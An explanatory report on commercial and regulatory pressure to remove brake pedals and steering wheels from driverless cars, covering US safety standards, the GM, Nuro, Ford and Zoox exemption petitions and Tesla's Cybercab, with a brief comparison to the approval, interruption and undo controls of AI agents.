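# Commercial pressure to remove manual override controls from autonomous products

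## What a manual override is and why cars had to have one

A manual override is a control that lets a person on the spot stop, correct or take over an automated system. The most familiar one is a car's brake pedal. Some companies now build passenger cars without a brake pedal or steering wheel, because a computer drives them on every trip. Software companies sell AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and increasingly act without asking first. Some critics say both kinds of company remove human control for reasons of cost and convenience, and make the safety argument afterwards or not at all.

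A manual override lets a passenger act when a driverless car's computer misses a danger. Suppose the car is heading towards a flooded street and the computer has not noticed the water. A passenger with a brake pedal can slow the car herself, but one with only a screen and a help button has to wait for a company employee to answer, describe the water and hope that the employee can get the car to stop in time. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, already has a vehicle much like the second one on the road. Quartz (2026) reports that it has no steering wheel or pedals. When the US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), allowed Zoox's demonstration rides, it noted that audio contact with the company's remote centre is possible at any time.

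### Override, fallback and help from a distance

People use "override" loosely for arrangements that work quite differently, and the flooded street helps to separate them. The passenger who presses the pedal has a manual override in the full sense: her foot decides when the car slows and how hard. An emergency stop is narrower. It is a button that orders the car to halt, while the software still chooses how hard to brake and where to pull over. (The "emergency brake" of US law is something else again. NHTSA (2022) defines it as a mechanism for stopping the vehicle after the ordinary brakes have failed.)

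If nobody in the car intervenes and the software detects that it cannot continue driving, a fallback has to take over. The fallback can be a person or another system. In a car without pedals, it is a system that brings the car to a minimal risk condition, which is a stable, stopped state. Some risk remains because another vehicle can still hit a car that has stopped in a traffic lane.

A company employee may also step in remotely. With remote assistance, the employee looks at the camera images and advises or instructs the car, for example to take the next street instead, but the car still drives itself. With remote driving, the employee steers and brakes over the data link. Both need a connection, and neither is a manual override, because the person with the control is not at the car.

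The standards body SAE International maintains a scale that engineers use to sort driving automation into six levels, 0 to 5. The main division for this report is between levels 3 and 4. Up to level 3, a person is the fallback. They drive or supervise throughout at the lower levels, while at level 3 the system drives but may need them to take over. At levels 4 and 5, the system is its own fallback. Level 4 systems work only within set limits, such as certain streets or weather, while level 5 systems have no such limits. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers levels 3 to 5, where hardware and software perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis.

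A level 3 car therefore needs a wheel and pedals. A level 4 car can do without them but may well still have them. In an advance notice of rulemaking in the Federal Register (2019), NHTSA said that its standards do not prohibit automated driving systems, and that these systems pose no difficulty in certification if the car keeps manual controls and conventional seats. Certification becomes difficult when a manufacturer leaves out the controls, which is a separate decision from automating the driving and needs its own justification.

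### How the safety standards work

Every new vehicle in the United States must meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) unless NHTSA exempts it. These are equipment and performance rules issued under the Safety Act of 1966. The 100-series standards are meant to prevent crashes, and the 200-series standards are meant to protect people during a crash. The law requires each standard to be practicable, meet a need for safety and be objective, meaning that the same test under the same conditions gives the same result.

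Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. NHTSA (2016) explained this system in a letter to Google, which then hoped to build a car without driver's controls. NHTSA tests vehicles to check that they comply, investigates defects and pursues recalls. The manufacturer does not have to run the official tests, as the Federal Register notice makes clear, but it must take reasonable care, and it may not certify a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading. A company that wants to sell a car without a pedal is therefore the first to judge whether the car is legal.

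The standards also leave a large gap, because they regulate the brakes but not the driver. States license drivers, so nobody thought the standards had to cover them. According to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA has acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) that replaces a human driver. The agency has no standard for whether a robotaxi's computer brakes when it should, although it can measure the car's stopping distance.

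### Which controls the standards require

The clearest requirement concerns the brakes. Under *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (eCFR, as of August 2026), the ordinary service brakes "shall be activated by means of a foot control". The parking brake needs a separate control, worked by hand or foot.

In its 2019 notice, NHTSA gave three reasons for having drivers brake by foot. Braking with a foot leaves both hands free for steering. Drivers always know where to find the pedal. A leg can also push harder than an arm, which mattered more before power brakes became common. These reasons rested on the expectation that a human driver would reliably use the brakes to avoid obstacles, and NHTSA wrote that it had to consider that expectation before dropping the pedal requirement.

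No standard requires an accelerator pedal, however, as NHTSA confirmed to Cannon (2026), in *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement*. FMVSS 124 requires only that the throttle return to idle when the driver releases the accelerator.

NHTSA agreed in its letter to Google that no FMVSS expressly requires a steering wheel, but the agency had written several standards on the assumption that there would be one. The test for electronic stability control in FMVSS 126, for instance, measures the steering wheel's angle in degrees, and NHTSA concluded that Google could not certify a car without a wheel to those provisions. Press accounts of the steering wheel rules are often wrong, or at least too simple. InsideEVs reported in July 2026 that robotaxis still need traditional controls under federal regulations, which is true of the brake pedal, but the regulations do not expressly require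 a wheel.

| Control | What the standards require | Standard | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service brake | A foot control | FMVSS 135 | eCFR |
| Parking brake | A separate hand or foot control | FMVSS 135 | eCFR |
| Turn signal | Cancels as the steering wheel turns, and also by a manual control | FMVSS 108 | NHTSA |
| Headlamp beam | A switch for the driver's hand or foot | FMVSS 108 | NHTSA |
| Steering wheel | No express requirement, but some provisions presuppose one | FMVSS 108, 126 | NHTSA |
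| Accelerator pedal | No requirement | None | Cannon |

US rules define the driver as the occupant who sits immediately behind the steering control system. Under a literal reading, a car without a steering wheel has no driver, so it is unclear how to apply any provision about what the driver must see or reach. The rules also define "manually operated driving controls" as controls that an occupant uses for real-time, sustained manipulation of the vehicle's steering or speed. A button that only ends the trip seems to fall outside that definition, so a car could have an emergency stop and still count as a car without manual controls.

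### Three legal routes to a car without controls

A company that wants to sell such a car can ask NHTSA for an exemption. Under Part 555 of the federal rules, the agency may let a manufacturer temporarily sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet every standard, as it did for Zoox in 2026.

Alternatively, the company can interpret the troublesome rule as not applying to its car and certify the car on that basis. In 2015, Google asked NHTSA to approve interpretations of this kind. It suggested that the word "driver" might be meaningless for its car, or might refer to the computer or to whoever sat in the left front seat. NHTSA accepted the computer as the driver, but this only partly helped Google because the agency would not ignore a rule's wording. FMVSS 114 requires that the service brake "be depressed" before the car shifts out of park, and NHTSA agreed that this need not involve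 a human foot. But FMVSS 135 specifies a foot control, and the agency held that no interpretation could override that plain language.

In its letter to Google, NHTSA also said that a manufacturer could not validly certify a car that the agency's test procedures could not test. NHTSA (2020) noted that the letter had made this point "without substantive discussion" and invited comments on it. If the existing procedures must be able to test a car, a manufacturer cannot certify one without a steering wheel if any required test needs one. The manufacturer would have more latitude to certify the car if reasonable care were enough.

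The remaining route is to change the rule. In 2019 NHTSA listed four options for a control that a standard requires: keep requiring it in all vehicles, stop requiring it in any, require it only in vehicles that people drive, or require a different control in vehicles that only an ADS drives. In June 2026 it proposed to require a brake pedal only in vehicles with manual driving controls.

### The same controls in an AI agent

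The user of an AI agent may have four controls that serve a similar purpose to the pedals in a car. Suppose an agent is clearing out a mailbox. It may show an approval prompt before it deletes four hundred messages and wait for the user to allow or refuse. The user may also interrupt the agent halfway through, take over and sort the rest by hand, or undo the deletion afterwards if the messages are still in the trash.

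Cars have close equivalents to interrupting an agent and taking over from it, but approval and undoing apply less well. A passenger cannot confirm each turn of the wheel, and nobody can undo a collision. An agent's actions vary much more in how easily they can be undone. A user may be able to restore a deleted draft with one click, but she may not be able to reverse a payment or recall a sent email. How much she loses when a company removes the approval prompt therefore depends heavily on which of the other three controls remain and whether she is watching.

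### Five reasons for removal, and how to tell them apart

Companies and regulators give five reasons for removing manual override controls, the most obvious of which is cost. In 2019 NHTSA wrote that requiring manual controls in a car no human will ever drive means "unnecessary design restrictions and regulatory expense". Another reason is convenience. Without those design restrictions, a car doesn't need a driver's position, so its seats can face each other in what the agency calls a "campfire" arrangement. Similarly, an AI agent without approval prompts doesn't keep interrupting its user.

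Access is the reason with the most obvious moral appeal, since a driverless car can carry people who are blind or otherwise unable to drive. This is a strong argument for automation, but it does little to justify removing the pedal, because a blind passenger can ride just as well in a driverless car that has one (unless removing it makes room for, say, a wheelchair). The 2019 notice also mentions speed to market. Vehicle manufacturers and technology companies urged NHTSA to use interpretations and exemptions in the near term rather than rely on the slower process of rewriting the standards.

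People who give safety as a reason for removing manual controls make at least three different claims. One is that computers drive better than humans. In NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs*, the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, predicted that its approach would reduce crashes and prevent deaths. If that is true, it favours driverless cars whether or not they have pedals. Another claim is that removing the controls does no harm. When NHTSA (2026) proposed dropping the windshield wiping and defrosting requirements for cars without manual controls, it gave regulatory burdens and costs as the reason and treated safety as a condition the change had to meet, saying it expected no adverse safety effects.

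The remaining claim, that the control itself is dangerous, is the only one that gives a safety reason for removing it. Google made this claim in 2015, arguing that occupants might try to override the computer's better decisions. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) repeats it with the example of a passenger who steps on the brake pedal, by accident or on purpose, and interferes with the ADS. The claim could well be right, since a person who has not been watching the road may be a poor judge of when to brake.

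A company's safety claim can be true even if the company also saves money, and most real decisions probably have several motives. A safety argument is also weak evidence of motive. NHTSA granted Zoox's exemption on the ground that the standards would otherwise prevent the sale of a car at least as safe overall as one that complies. Any company that seeks an exemption on that ground has to argue safety, whatever its reason for removing the pedal.

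Better evidence would come from comparing the same automation with and without the control. Comparisons of crash rates between robotaxis and human drivers cannot settle the matter, since they measure the automation. Records of interventions could help if they show how often a person's braking prevented a crash and how often it caused one. Evidence of how a company treated the alternatives could also help. If the worry is a passenger's stray foot, a pedal that locks or folds away while the computer drives might remove the danger and still be available in a breakdown, and US rules already provide for controls that stow. A company concerned mainly with safety would have compared those designs before deciding to omit the pedal, and would have a dated analysis to show for it. If the analysis dates from after the design, or if the company would have omitted the pedal whatever the results, the commercial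 explanation is more likely.

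## Exemption petitions: what companies argued and what the regulator accepted

A company that asks NHTSA for an exemption must explain in writing why its vehicle is safe without equipment that the standards require. A petition is therefore the most likely place to find a public, dated safety analysis of leaving out the brake pedal, if one exists. General Motors (GM) filed the first of the well-known petitions in 2018. Nuro, Ford and Zoox filed others, and GM filed a second with its subsidiary Cruise. Only Nuro and Zoox received exemptions, and Nuro's vehicle carries only goods.

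### What a company has to show

Section 30113 of title 49 of the US Code allows the Secretary of Transportation to exempt vehicles from a safety standard for a limited time. The Secretary has delegated that power to NHTSA, and Part 555 of the federal rules specifies what an application must contain. NHTSA has to conclude that an exemption would be in the public interest and would fit the aims of the Safety Act. It also has to find that one of four grounds applies, which appear in NHTSA's *General Motors, LLC—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2019):

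- **Hardship.** Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a manufacturer that has tried in good faith to comply.
- **New safety feature.** The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
- **Low emissions.** The exemption would make it easier to develop or road-test a low-emission vehicle, without unreasonably lowering its safety.
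- **Equal overall safety.** Compliance would prevent the manufacturer from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as vehicles that have no exemption.

A company that petitions on safety-feature or low-emission grounds must state that it will sell no more than 2,500 exempted vehicles in the United States in any 12 months. Bills in Congress would raise that cap. Zoox asked for the same number in its petition, which it based on equal overall safety.

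That ground covers cars that fail a standard but are no less safe as a result. For example, a car might stop as quickly as an ordinary one and protect its passengers as well in a crash, but have no brake pedal because nobody on board will ever drive. FMVSS 135 prohibits the sale of that car. NHTSA can exempt it if the agency agrees that the car is as safe overall as one with a pedal and that an exemption serves the public interest.

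NHTSA had granted exemptions for decades before any driverless car needed one, usually by considering the purpose of each standard in turn. GM's *Safety Petition* (2018) cites precedents. NHTSA exempted Clarity Group, a maker of electric cars and trucks, from portions of six standards after deciding that each failure to comply was "technical only". In 1995 the agency renewed an exemption for the Kewet, a small electric car with no airbag, after noting the manufacturer's argument that the car was slow and would stay off freeways. Such limits on use can make up for missing equipment, and the driverless petitions rely on them heavily.

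### General Motors, 2018

GM wanted to build a version of its electric Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel, pedals or manual gear selector, and to run it in a ride-sharing fleet that GM would control. It asked for exemption from parts of 16 standards, on the safety-feature and low-emission grounds. The law firm Foley quotes Dan Ammann, then GM's president, as explaining that GM needed to petition because "a car without a steering wheel can't have a steering wheel airbag". GM called the word "exemption" a misnomer because, in its view, the car met the purpose of every standard by other means.

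Most of GM's reasons concerned safety. It wrote that human error or behaviour leads to 94 percent of crashes, that self-driving technology could save tens of thousands of lives, and that every day of delay was "a day in which we are losing lives that could be saved". These arguments for automation would apply equally to a driverless Bolt with a brake pedal. They also depend on the computer not making too many errors of its own.

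Two of GM's points do concern the controls themselves. In a single sentence of its section on controls, GM said that without them passengers "cannot interfere, purposefully or inadvertently" with the vehicle's safe operation. In its discussion of FMVSS 203 and 204, which protect a driver from being thrown against the steering wheel or crushed by the column, GM also argued that removing the wheel eliminates the chest and face injuries it can cause. This is a real benefit, but it doesn't support removing the pedal.

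For the remaining standards, GM mostly argued that the change did no harm. The ADS would send braking commands electronically to the brake controller, and the car would meet the same stopping distances as before. Cameras, radar and lidar (laser sensing) would replace the mirrors. Because NHTSA's stability test requires turning a steering wheel, GM planned to run the stability and brake tests on special versions of the car with ordinary driving controls, and to use the results to certify the car without them. GM could evidently build the same car with a wheel and pedals, and intended to build some, so incompatibility with the automation was not its reason for leaving them out of the fleet.

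GM also cited convenience and access in the petition. It promised an interior designed for passengers "rather than human drivers" and wrote that the car would help bring "the freedom of mobility to virtually anyone". It said little about cost. GM mentioned the low maintenance needs of electric cars and the thousands of jobs the industry would create, but did not argue that a car without a steering wheel is cheaper to make.

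GM also argued that NHTSA should consider only whether each piece of equipment achieved "the safety purpose and intent" of the relevant standard, and handle everything else through its ordinary powers over defects. It wrote that NHTSA had never created a standard, even a de facto one, before a new technology went on sale. Under GM's approach, the agency would not use an exemption to set a test of how well the computer drives.

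When NHTSA published the petition 14 months later, it seemed to be planning a broader inquiry. It described the case as the first in which it would have to compare a vehicle in which an ADS makes all the driving decisions with one in which a human makes most of them. It wrote that this difference could affect how much good the required safety technologies do, and it asked the public to help it work out how to compare the two.

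NHTSA never granted GM's request. The exemption would have lasted two years at first, but GM had told the agency that it would probably seek a renewal if the standards had not been rewritten by then, and that it would keep the cars running for their normal service life. A temporary exemption can therefore put cars without controls on the road for much longer than two years.

### Nuro, Ford and the Origin

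Nuro's February 2020 exemption is a weaker precedent than it may seem. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed Vehicle* (2020) exempted a small delivery robot from three requirements of FMVSS 500, the standard for low-speed vehicles, covering mirrors, the windshield and the rear camera display. On the camera, NHTSA waived only the limit on "linger time", which is how long the image stays on the screen, and kept the other rear visibility requirements. Nuro relied on the low-emission ground and on equal overall safety.

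The vehicle carried no riders, so their convenience and access were barely relevant, and nobody on board lost a manual override. A mirror helps nobody in an empty vehicle, so the claim that removing it did no harm was about as strong as such a claim can be. That claim is harder to make when a person inside a moving car can see a danger but has no pedal to press.

In July 2021, Ford asked NHTSA for an exemption from parts of seven standards, including FMVSS 101, which covers a car's controls and displays. NHTSA invited comments almost a year later in *Ford Motor Company—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2022). Ford told the agency on 13 February 2023 that it was withdrawing the petition, so NHTSA never ruled on Ford's arguments.

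On the same day as Ford's notice, NHTSA published *General Motors—Receipt of Petition for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2022), about the Cruise Origin. GM and Cruise had asked NHTSA to exempt the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, from portions of six standards, including the one on gear selection. In the *Origin 555 Petition*, GM again made safety its first argument, with an appendix on the vehicle's "Comparative Advantages to Improving Roadway Safety". Another appendix covered the vehicle's redundant systems and fallback. That information is more relevant to removing manual controls than statistics about human drivers, because a passenger would most want a brake pedal when the automation fails. GM dropped the Origin in July 2024 without having received an exemption. Its chief executive, Mary Barra, told shareholders that the reasons included cost and regulatory uncertainty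 over the vehicle's unique design.

These outcomes are weak evidence of how good the arguments were, because GM and Ford both gave up before NHTSA ruled. Insurance Journal (2026) reported in March 2026 that NHTSA had spent years reviewing several exemption petitions without acting on them. In the Origin's case, the regulatory uncertainty was one of the reasons for giving up.

### Zoox certifies its own car

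Zoox at first sought no exemption. On 30 June 2022 it certified that its robotaxi met every applicable safety standard, although the car had no steering wheel or pedals, and announced this in a press release.

NHTSA responded in September with a list of questions, *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, and penalties of up to $24,423 a day for failing to answer fully. It asked whether the car had a driver in the legal sense and whether Zoox believed that any standard ceased to apply because the car lacked a brake pedal. It also asked about windshield wipers. Zoox had written on Twitter that wipers keep a driver's view clear and that "Zoox isn't a car so it doesn't have that issue".

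In its November 2022 reply to NHTSA, Zoox (2022) said it had classified its vehicle as a passenger car, identified the standards for passenger cars, and assessed which requirements applied to the vehicle's design. It tested the vehicle against twenty standards using NHTSA's published procedures as written, and against four more with minor adjustments to the procedures. For another three, it devised its own way of applying the controls but otherwise followed NHTSA's procedures.

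Zoox's legal case had two parts, the first of which concerned testing. NHTSA had warned Google about cars that the agency's procedures could not test. Zoox countered with a December 2020 notice in which NHTSA took the opposite view, that a manufacturer may certify such a car if it acts in good faith and with reasonable care. This was a good argument, and it dealt with the problem of steering tests for a car with no steering wheel.

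The second part concerned equipment. Zoox argued that safety standards are supposed to require performance without dictating design, and that NHTSA had often read old rules flexibly to accommodate new technology. In 1999, for example, the agency told the maker of a hybrid car that the car could comply with FMVSS 102 because its design satisfied the rule's purpose, even though its start/stop system broke the literal wording. Zoox wanted the same treatment for requirements that seemed to call for manual controls. But NHTSA had already refused, in its letter to Google, to set aside the words "foot control" through interpretation, and reasonable care in testing does not satisfy a requirement for a pedal that the vehicle lacks.

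In March 2023 NHTSA opened a formal inquiry, AQ23001, into the basis of Zoox's certification. The opening summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023), cites concerns that Zoox might have relied on "unilaterally developed test procedures" and might have decided for itself that certain standards did not apply. NHTSA staff later inspected two of the cars. In December 2024 they sent Zoox a report that listed "multiple apparent noncompliances", according to the closing summary, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). That summary also calls Zoox "an outlier in the industry" for certifying its cars when it could have sought an exemption.

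Zoox applied to NHTSA for an exemption on 5 June 2025 but maintained that it had certified its cars in good faith under a reasonable reading of the standards. In its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025), the company recognised that NHTSA read them to require hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors, and said it was applying "in order to resolve this matter". It still thought NHTSA could settle the question by interpretation. It also stated that it would keep operating its existing robotaxis on public roads while the agency considered the request.

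NHTSA closed the 29-month inquiry into 64 vehicles on 4 August 2025, the day it granted that request. It had identified apparent noncompliances but made no final ruling on whether the certification had been valid. As a condition of the exemption, Zoox had to cover or remove any statement that its cars complied with all the standards. Zoox also had to correct its statement to the California Public Utilities Commission that the robotaxi was certified to all federal standards. Later that month, Zoox (2025) sent the commission an updated request "to reflect the change" in its certification status.

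This episode is mixed evidence for the charge that safety comes afterwards. Zoox put cars on the road based on its own reading of the law, and NHTSA, which wrote the standards, disagreed with that reading. But the dispute was about what the standards require, and NHTSA does not accuse Zoox in its summaries of building a car with poor brakes.

### From free rides to fares

The August 2025 exemption was for demonstrations and came under a different part of the law, section 30114. That section allows NHTSA to exempt vehicles for particular purposes without the finding of equal overall safety that section 30113 can require. The agency had used it mainly for imported vehicles. Between 2016 and 2024, it exempted 347 of them with automated driving systems for projects in 31 states, and it was now extending the practice to vehicles made in the United States.

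Zoox could carry members of the public but could not charge them fares. Its cars had to stay on listed routes, with speed limits of 25 mph in San Francisco, 40 mph in Foster City and 45 mph in the Las Vegas area. They could not run in heavy rain, snow, dense fog or winds above 25 mph. Zoox could run no more than 50 cars at a time until it had submitted a full month's report and met with the agency to discuss it. Other conditions covered how staff could stop or move a car remotely.

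Zoox had one business day to notify NHTSA of a crash or an injury, and five for lesser events, such as a car stuck in a traffic lane for more than two minutes. Each month it had to list every unplanned disengagement of the automation, every unplanned input from a remote assistant, every attempt to reach a minimal risk condition, and every loss of connection longer than 15 seconds. NHTSA could change, suspend or revoke the permission at its discretion.

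On 22 August 2025, Zoox applied under Part 555 for permission to deploy up to 2,500 cars a year commercially for two years. The Federal Register's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements* (2026) lists the eight standards involved, which cover defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, window glass and two aspects of protecting occupants in a crash. NHTSA uses the brake pedal as its example, which the car lacks because Zoox designed it "never to be operated by a human driver". This explains why the car does not comply, but not why Zoox wanted a car that no human could operate, even in an emergency.

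NHTSA received 120 comments on Zoox's petition. The Transportation Trades Department, a federation of transport unions, urged the agency to reject it entirely. TTD (2026) argued that Zoox had not provided the "comprehensive, transparent, and verifiable information" needed to establish equal safety, and warned that outsiders might gain access to the vehicle's controls. If NHTSA did grant an exemption, the unions wanted Zoox to keep operational control of its cars at all times and to report on its safety workforce. Their concern about hacking is also a reason to keep manual controls, because a mechanical brake pedal would give passengers in a driverless car one control that nobody could reach over a network.

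Zoox's supporters argued mainly that the standards were out of date. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, wrote that the standards were based on the assumption that a human operator would be present and in control. MEMA (2026), which represents vehicle suppliers, argued that the law does not demand strict compliance where another design is equally safe, and that controlled exemptions allow companies to validate new technology in the real world. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comment on Zoox NHTSA Exemption Petition* (Crenshaw, 2026) added that approval would speed up deployment and help maintain American leadership in automated driving. National leadership is a respectable commercial reason, but it has no bearing on whether the car should have a pedal.

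The grant took effect on 31 July 2026, a little over eleven months after Zoox applied, and runs for two years. Ford had waited slightly longer than that for NHTSA to publish its petition. NHTSA accepted the ground Zoox had put forward and exempted the car from certain requirements in all eight standards. Zoox may not sell the cars to the public, and it still needs state and local approval to charge for rides. A Reuters report in Carrier Management (2026) called the approval a first for the autonomous ride industry.

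| Petition | Requirements at issue | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Bolt-based car (2018) | Parts of 16 standards | NHTSA published it in 2019 and never granted it | NHTSA |
| Nuro, delivery robot | Three provisions of FMVSS 500 | NHTSA granted it in February 2020 | NHTSA |
| Ford (2021) | Portions of seven standards | Ford withdrew it in February 2023 | NHTSA |
| GM and Cruise, Origin (2022) | Portions of six standards | GM ended the vehicle first | NHTSA |
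| Zoox, robotaxi (2025) | Portions of eight standards | NHTSA granted it from 31 July 2026 | NHTSA |

### What "equal overall safety" compares

NHTSA found the Zoox car at least as safe overall as a compliant one. Axios explains that the decision depends on the vehicle's performance, such as whether it stops in the same distance as a car with a brake pedal or a shorter one. NHTSA did not find that the computer drives at least as well as a person. In a passage that Axios quotes, the agency wrote that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" from an automated driving system when deciding whether to grant an exemption.

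Stopping for an obstacle involves noticing it, deciding to brake, and slowing the car. The brake standard covers only the slowing. In a Zoox, a computer does the noticing and deciding instead of a driver. If a Zoox and an ordinary car have equally good brakes, they count as equal under the standard, even if the Zoox computer notices the obstacle a second later than a person would. At 25 mph, a car travels about 37 feet in that second.

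A sound legal argument supports NHTSA's position. No federal standard measures how well the software drives, so a company may put the same software in a car that keeps its wheel and pedals and sell it without seeking approval. The law requires NHTSA to compare Zoox's car with vehicles that have no exemption. If those vehicles do not have to meet a driving standard, it would be odd to impose one on Zoox merely because its car lacks manual controls.

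As a judgement about safety, though, the argument leaves out the pedal's purpose. NHTSA explained in 2019 that it required a foot brake because it expected a human to use it to avoid obstacles. In a car with both an ADS and a pedal, someone may still be able to do that when the software fails. Removing the pedal eliminates this possibility without changing the stopping distance. A comparison of braking hardware therefore doesn't account for the passenger's ability to intervene, or for the harm a passenger's foot might do, which was GM's worry. A company can win an exemption without testing the same automated car with and without the pedal.

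The agency's view also looks narrower than it did in 2019, when it told the public that GM's petition would require comparing an ADS with a human driver. GM had urged the agency to check the equipment against the purpose of each standard rather than invent a driving test, and by 2026 the agency had come close to that approach. The cases are not identical, since GM relied on other grounds. But every exemption also requires a finding about the public interest, and one could reasonably argue that this includes how well a driverless car drives. In 2019 NHTSA said the Secretary had a duty to "look comprehensively" at the request.

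Commenting on the Zoox decision, Rob Grant, a former executive at Cruise and other autonomous vehicle companies, told Axios that the performance of an automated driving system "is not a central consideration of meeting the standards" and that NHTSA had now stated this on the record. Cathy Chase, who leads a highway safety advocacy group, saw "a finger on the scale" in favour of mass deployment and complained that there was not yet evidence that the vehicles were safe. Both can be right, because applying NHTSA's standard would not have produced the evidence Chase wants.

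### Oversight after the fact

NHTSA uses the terms of Zoox's exemption to oversee how the software drives. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, told Reuters that the systems on the Zoox car exceed the equivalent requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that the agency still wants "to make sure that the automated driving system will operate appropriately". NHTSA issues Operational Authorizations under what it calls an enhanced oversight condition, and may update and expand them as the technology matures. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, publish maps of where its cars run and base all its remote operators in the United States. The agency can tighten the conditions depending on how the cars behave, and Morrison told Reuters it could "pull the exemption if we see major safety issues".

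The law allows NHTSA to grant an exemption on whatever terms it considers appropriate, and the Federal Register notice of March 2026 had already raised the possibility of operating terms that the agency could change by public letter, without a new proceeding. NHTSA may be unable to require the software to pass a driving test before granting an exemption, but it can restrict the cars to a few streets afterwards until it is satisfied with how they perform. The 50-car limit on the demonstration fleet worked similarly.

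The evidence is now being gathered while the public rides in the cars and walks in front of them. In July 2026, the month of the grant, Morrison wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles to update their software, because they might fail to detect heavy smoke, particularly at active emergencies. The letter and recall can be read as effective oversight. However, measuring stopping distance would not have revealed this defect, because the brakes worked but the computer might not have applied them.

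NHTSA also has no agreed standard for judging the reports it will receive. Morrison expects the first federal standards for automated driving systems by the end of the Trump administration, while Axios reports a plan to develop them with an affiliate of SAE International over the next three years. Zoox's exemption expires in July 2028, quite possibly before either effort is finished. Until then, NHTSA will have to use its own judgement to decide whether to expand the service or stop it.

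The exemption process is also getting easier for companies. In July 2026, NHTSA announced changes to the rules, including one that would let its administrator apply an exemption to vehicles built before the exemption took effect. A company could then build a fleet without manual controls and get permission for it afterward, which would give the company more reason to treat the design as settled before the regulator has considered it.

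### Reasons on paper and reasons in fact

GM and Zoox both began with safety arguments, then claimed environmental benefits and promised better mobility. Zoox's 2022 reply to NHTSA is typical. In it, the company claimed more than 100 safety innovations, including a horseshoe-shaped airbag, said the design also aimed at "optimizing passenger comfort", and committed to "mobility for all". Neither company cited the price of a steering wheel as a reason for omitting it.

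Cost may have mattered to GM, Nuro and Zoox even if their petitions don't show it. All three applied on grounds other than hardship, the only ground on which an applicant's finances count. A company that wrote "we removed the pedal to save money" would gain nothing and might weaken its case on the public interest, so companies with very different motives would file much the same petition.

On its face, Zoox's timeline fits the charge that companies settle the design first and make the safety argument later. Zoox began testing prototypes in 2018 and unveiled the car in December 2020. In 2022 it argued that the car complied with federal safety standards. It formally applied for an exemption only in August 2025, after NHTSA had rejected that position, and argued that the car was equally safe even though it did not comply.

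But a petition has to describe a particular vehicle, so a company will nearly always file it after making the main design decisions, however carefully it made them. Zoox also told NHTSA that it had studied the safety purpose of each equipment requirement and passed the applicable ones to its engineers for use in the design. The charge is wrong about Zoox if the company did this before dropping the pedal, but partly right if it did so to defend a car it had already decided to build.

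The documents that could settle this are largely confidential. Zoox's explanation of how it decided which standards applied is blacked out in the public copy of its 2022 reply. NHTSA withheld every attachment to the June 2025 request, and the public versions of the commercial application, its appendices and Zoox's answers to the agency's questions all have redactions. Companies have legitimate reasons to protect technical secrets, so the redactions are not evidence of bad faith. Zoox may well have compared its design with a pedal that locks or folds away, and recorded the result years ago in one of those files. If so, NHTSA may have read the comparison, but it is not available to Zoox's passengers.

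## Tesla's Cybercab: certified without controls and without an exemption

On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering paid rides in Austin, Texas, in the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Zoox had needed an exemption before it could charge fares in a similar car, but Tesla did not apply for one. It certified that the Cybercab meets all applicable safety standards, as any carmaker does for an ordinary sedan, and notified NHTSA.

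The first riders were shareholders and friendly influencers, who reportedly had to sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Electrek's *Tesla Cybercab is already under NHTSA investigation after launch*. Other users of Tesla's app followed. Tesla's shares rose more than 5 percent that day (The Texas Tribune, 2026) but fell nearly 6 percent the next, when NHTSA announced that it was investigating the certification.

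Certification has a large commercial advantage over an exemption, which would limit Tesla to 2,500 cars a year. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) explains that chief executive Elon Musk's strategy depends on making Cybercabs by the millions. The cap would not yet have constrained Tesla in September, when NHTSA put the number of Cybercabs at only about 1,000. But certification also let Tesla avoid more immediate burdens. When Zoox applied for an exemption, it waited eleven months for a decision, had to let the public comment on its application, and accepted conditions on how it runs its cars.

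### Tesla's legal argument

Tesla has not published its legal reasoning, so outsiders have had to piece it together from a few remarks by the company and from NHTSA's questions. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, describes what he considers Tesla's likely defence. Spelled out, it has four steps:

1. A manufacturer certifies that its car meets all *applicable* standards. It can ignore a standard that does not apply.
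2. Many requirements concern equipment that a human driver uses, such as a pedal to press or a mirror to look in.
3. A Cybercab has no human driver. The ADS does all the driving, and no occupant sits behind a steering control, which is how US rules define a driver.
4. Requirements for a driver's controls therefore do not apply to the Cybercab. Tesla breaches nothing by leaving the controls out, so its certificate is true and it needs no exemption.

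The compliance stickers on Cybercabs at Tesla's Texas factory show only that Tesla has certified the cars, because Tesla applies the stickers itself. Some press accounts nonetheless suggest that the car passes every standard. In April, Electrek's *Tesla confirms Cybercab production has started despite delays in unsupervised driving* (2026) reported that Tesla had designed the Cybercab to comply with all existing standards, and treated the stickers as confirmation.

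The argument works quite well for the requirement that the turn signal cancel as the steering wheel turns, which makes little sense in a car without a steering wheel. It is also reasonable for mirrors, whose purpose is to give a driver a view. It is much harder to apply to the brake. FMVSS 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes, in a sentence that does not mention a driver. The standard covers light vehicles, which include the Cybercab whether a person or a computer drives it.

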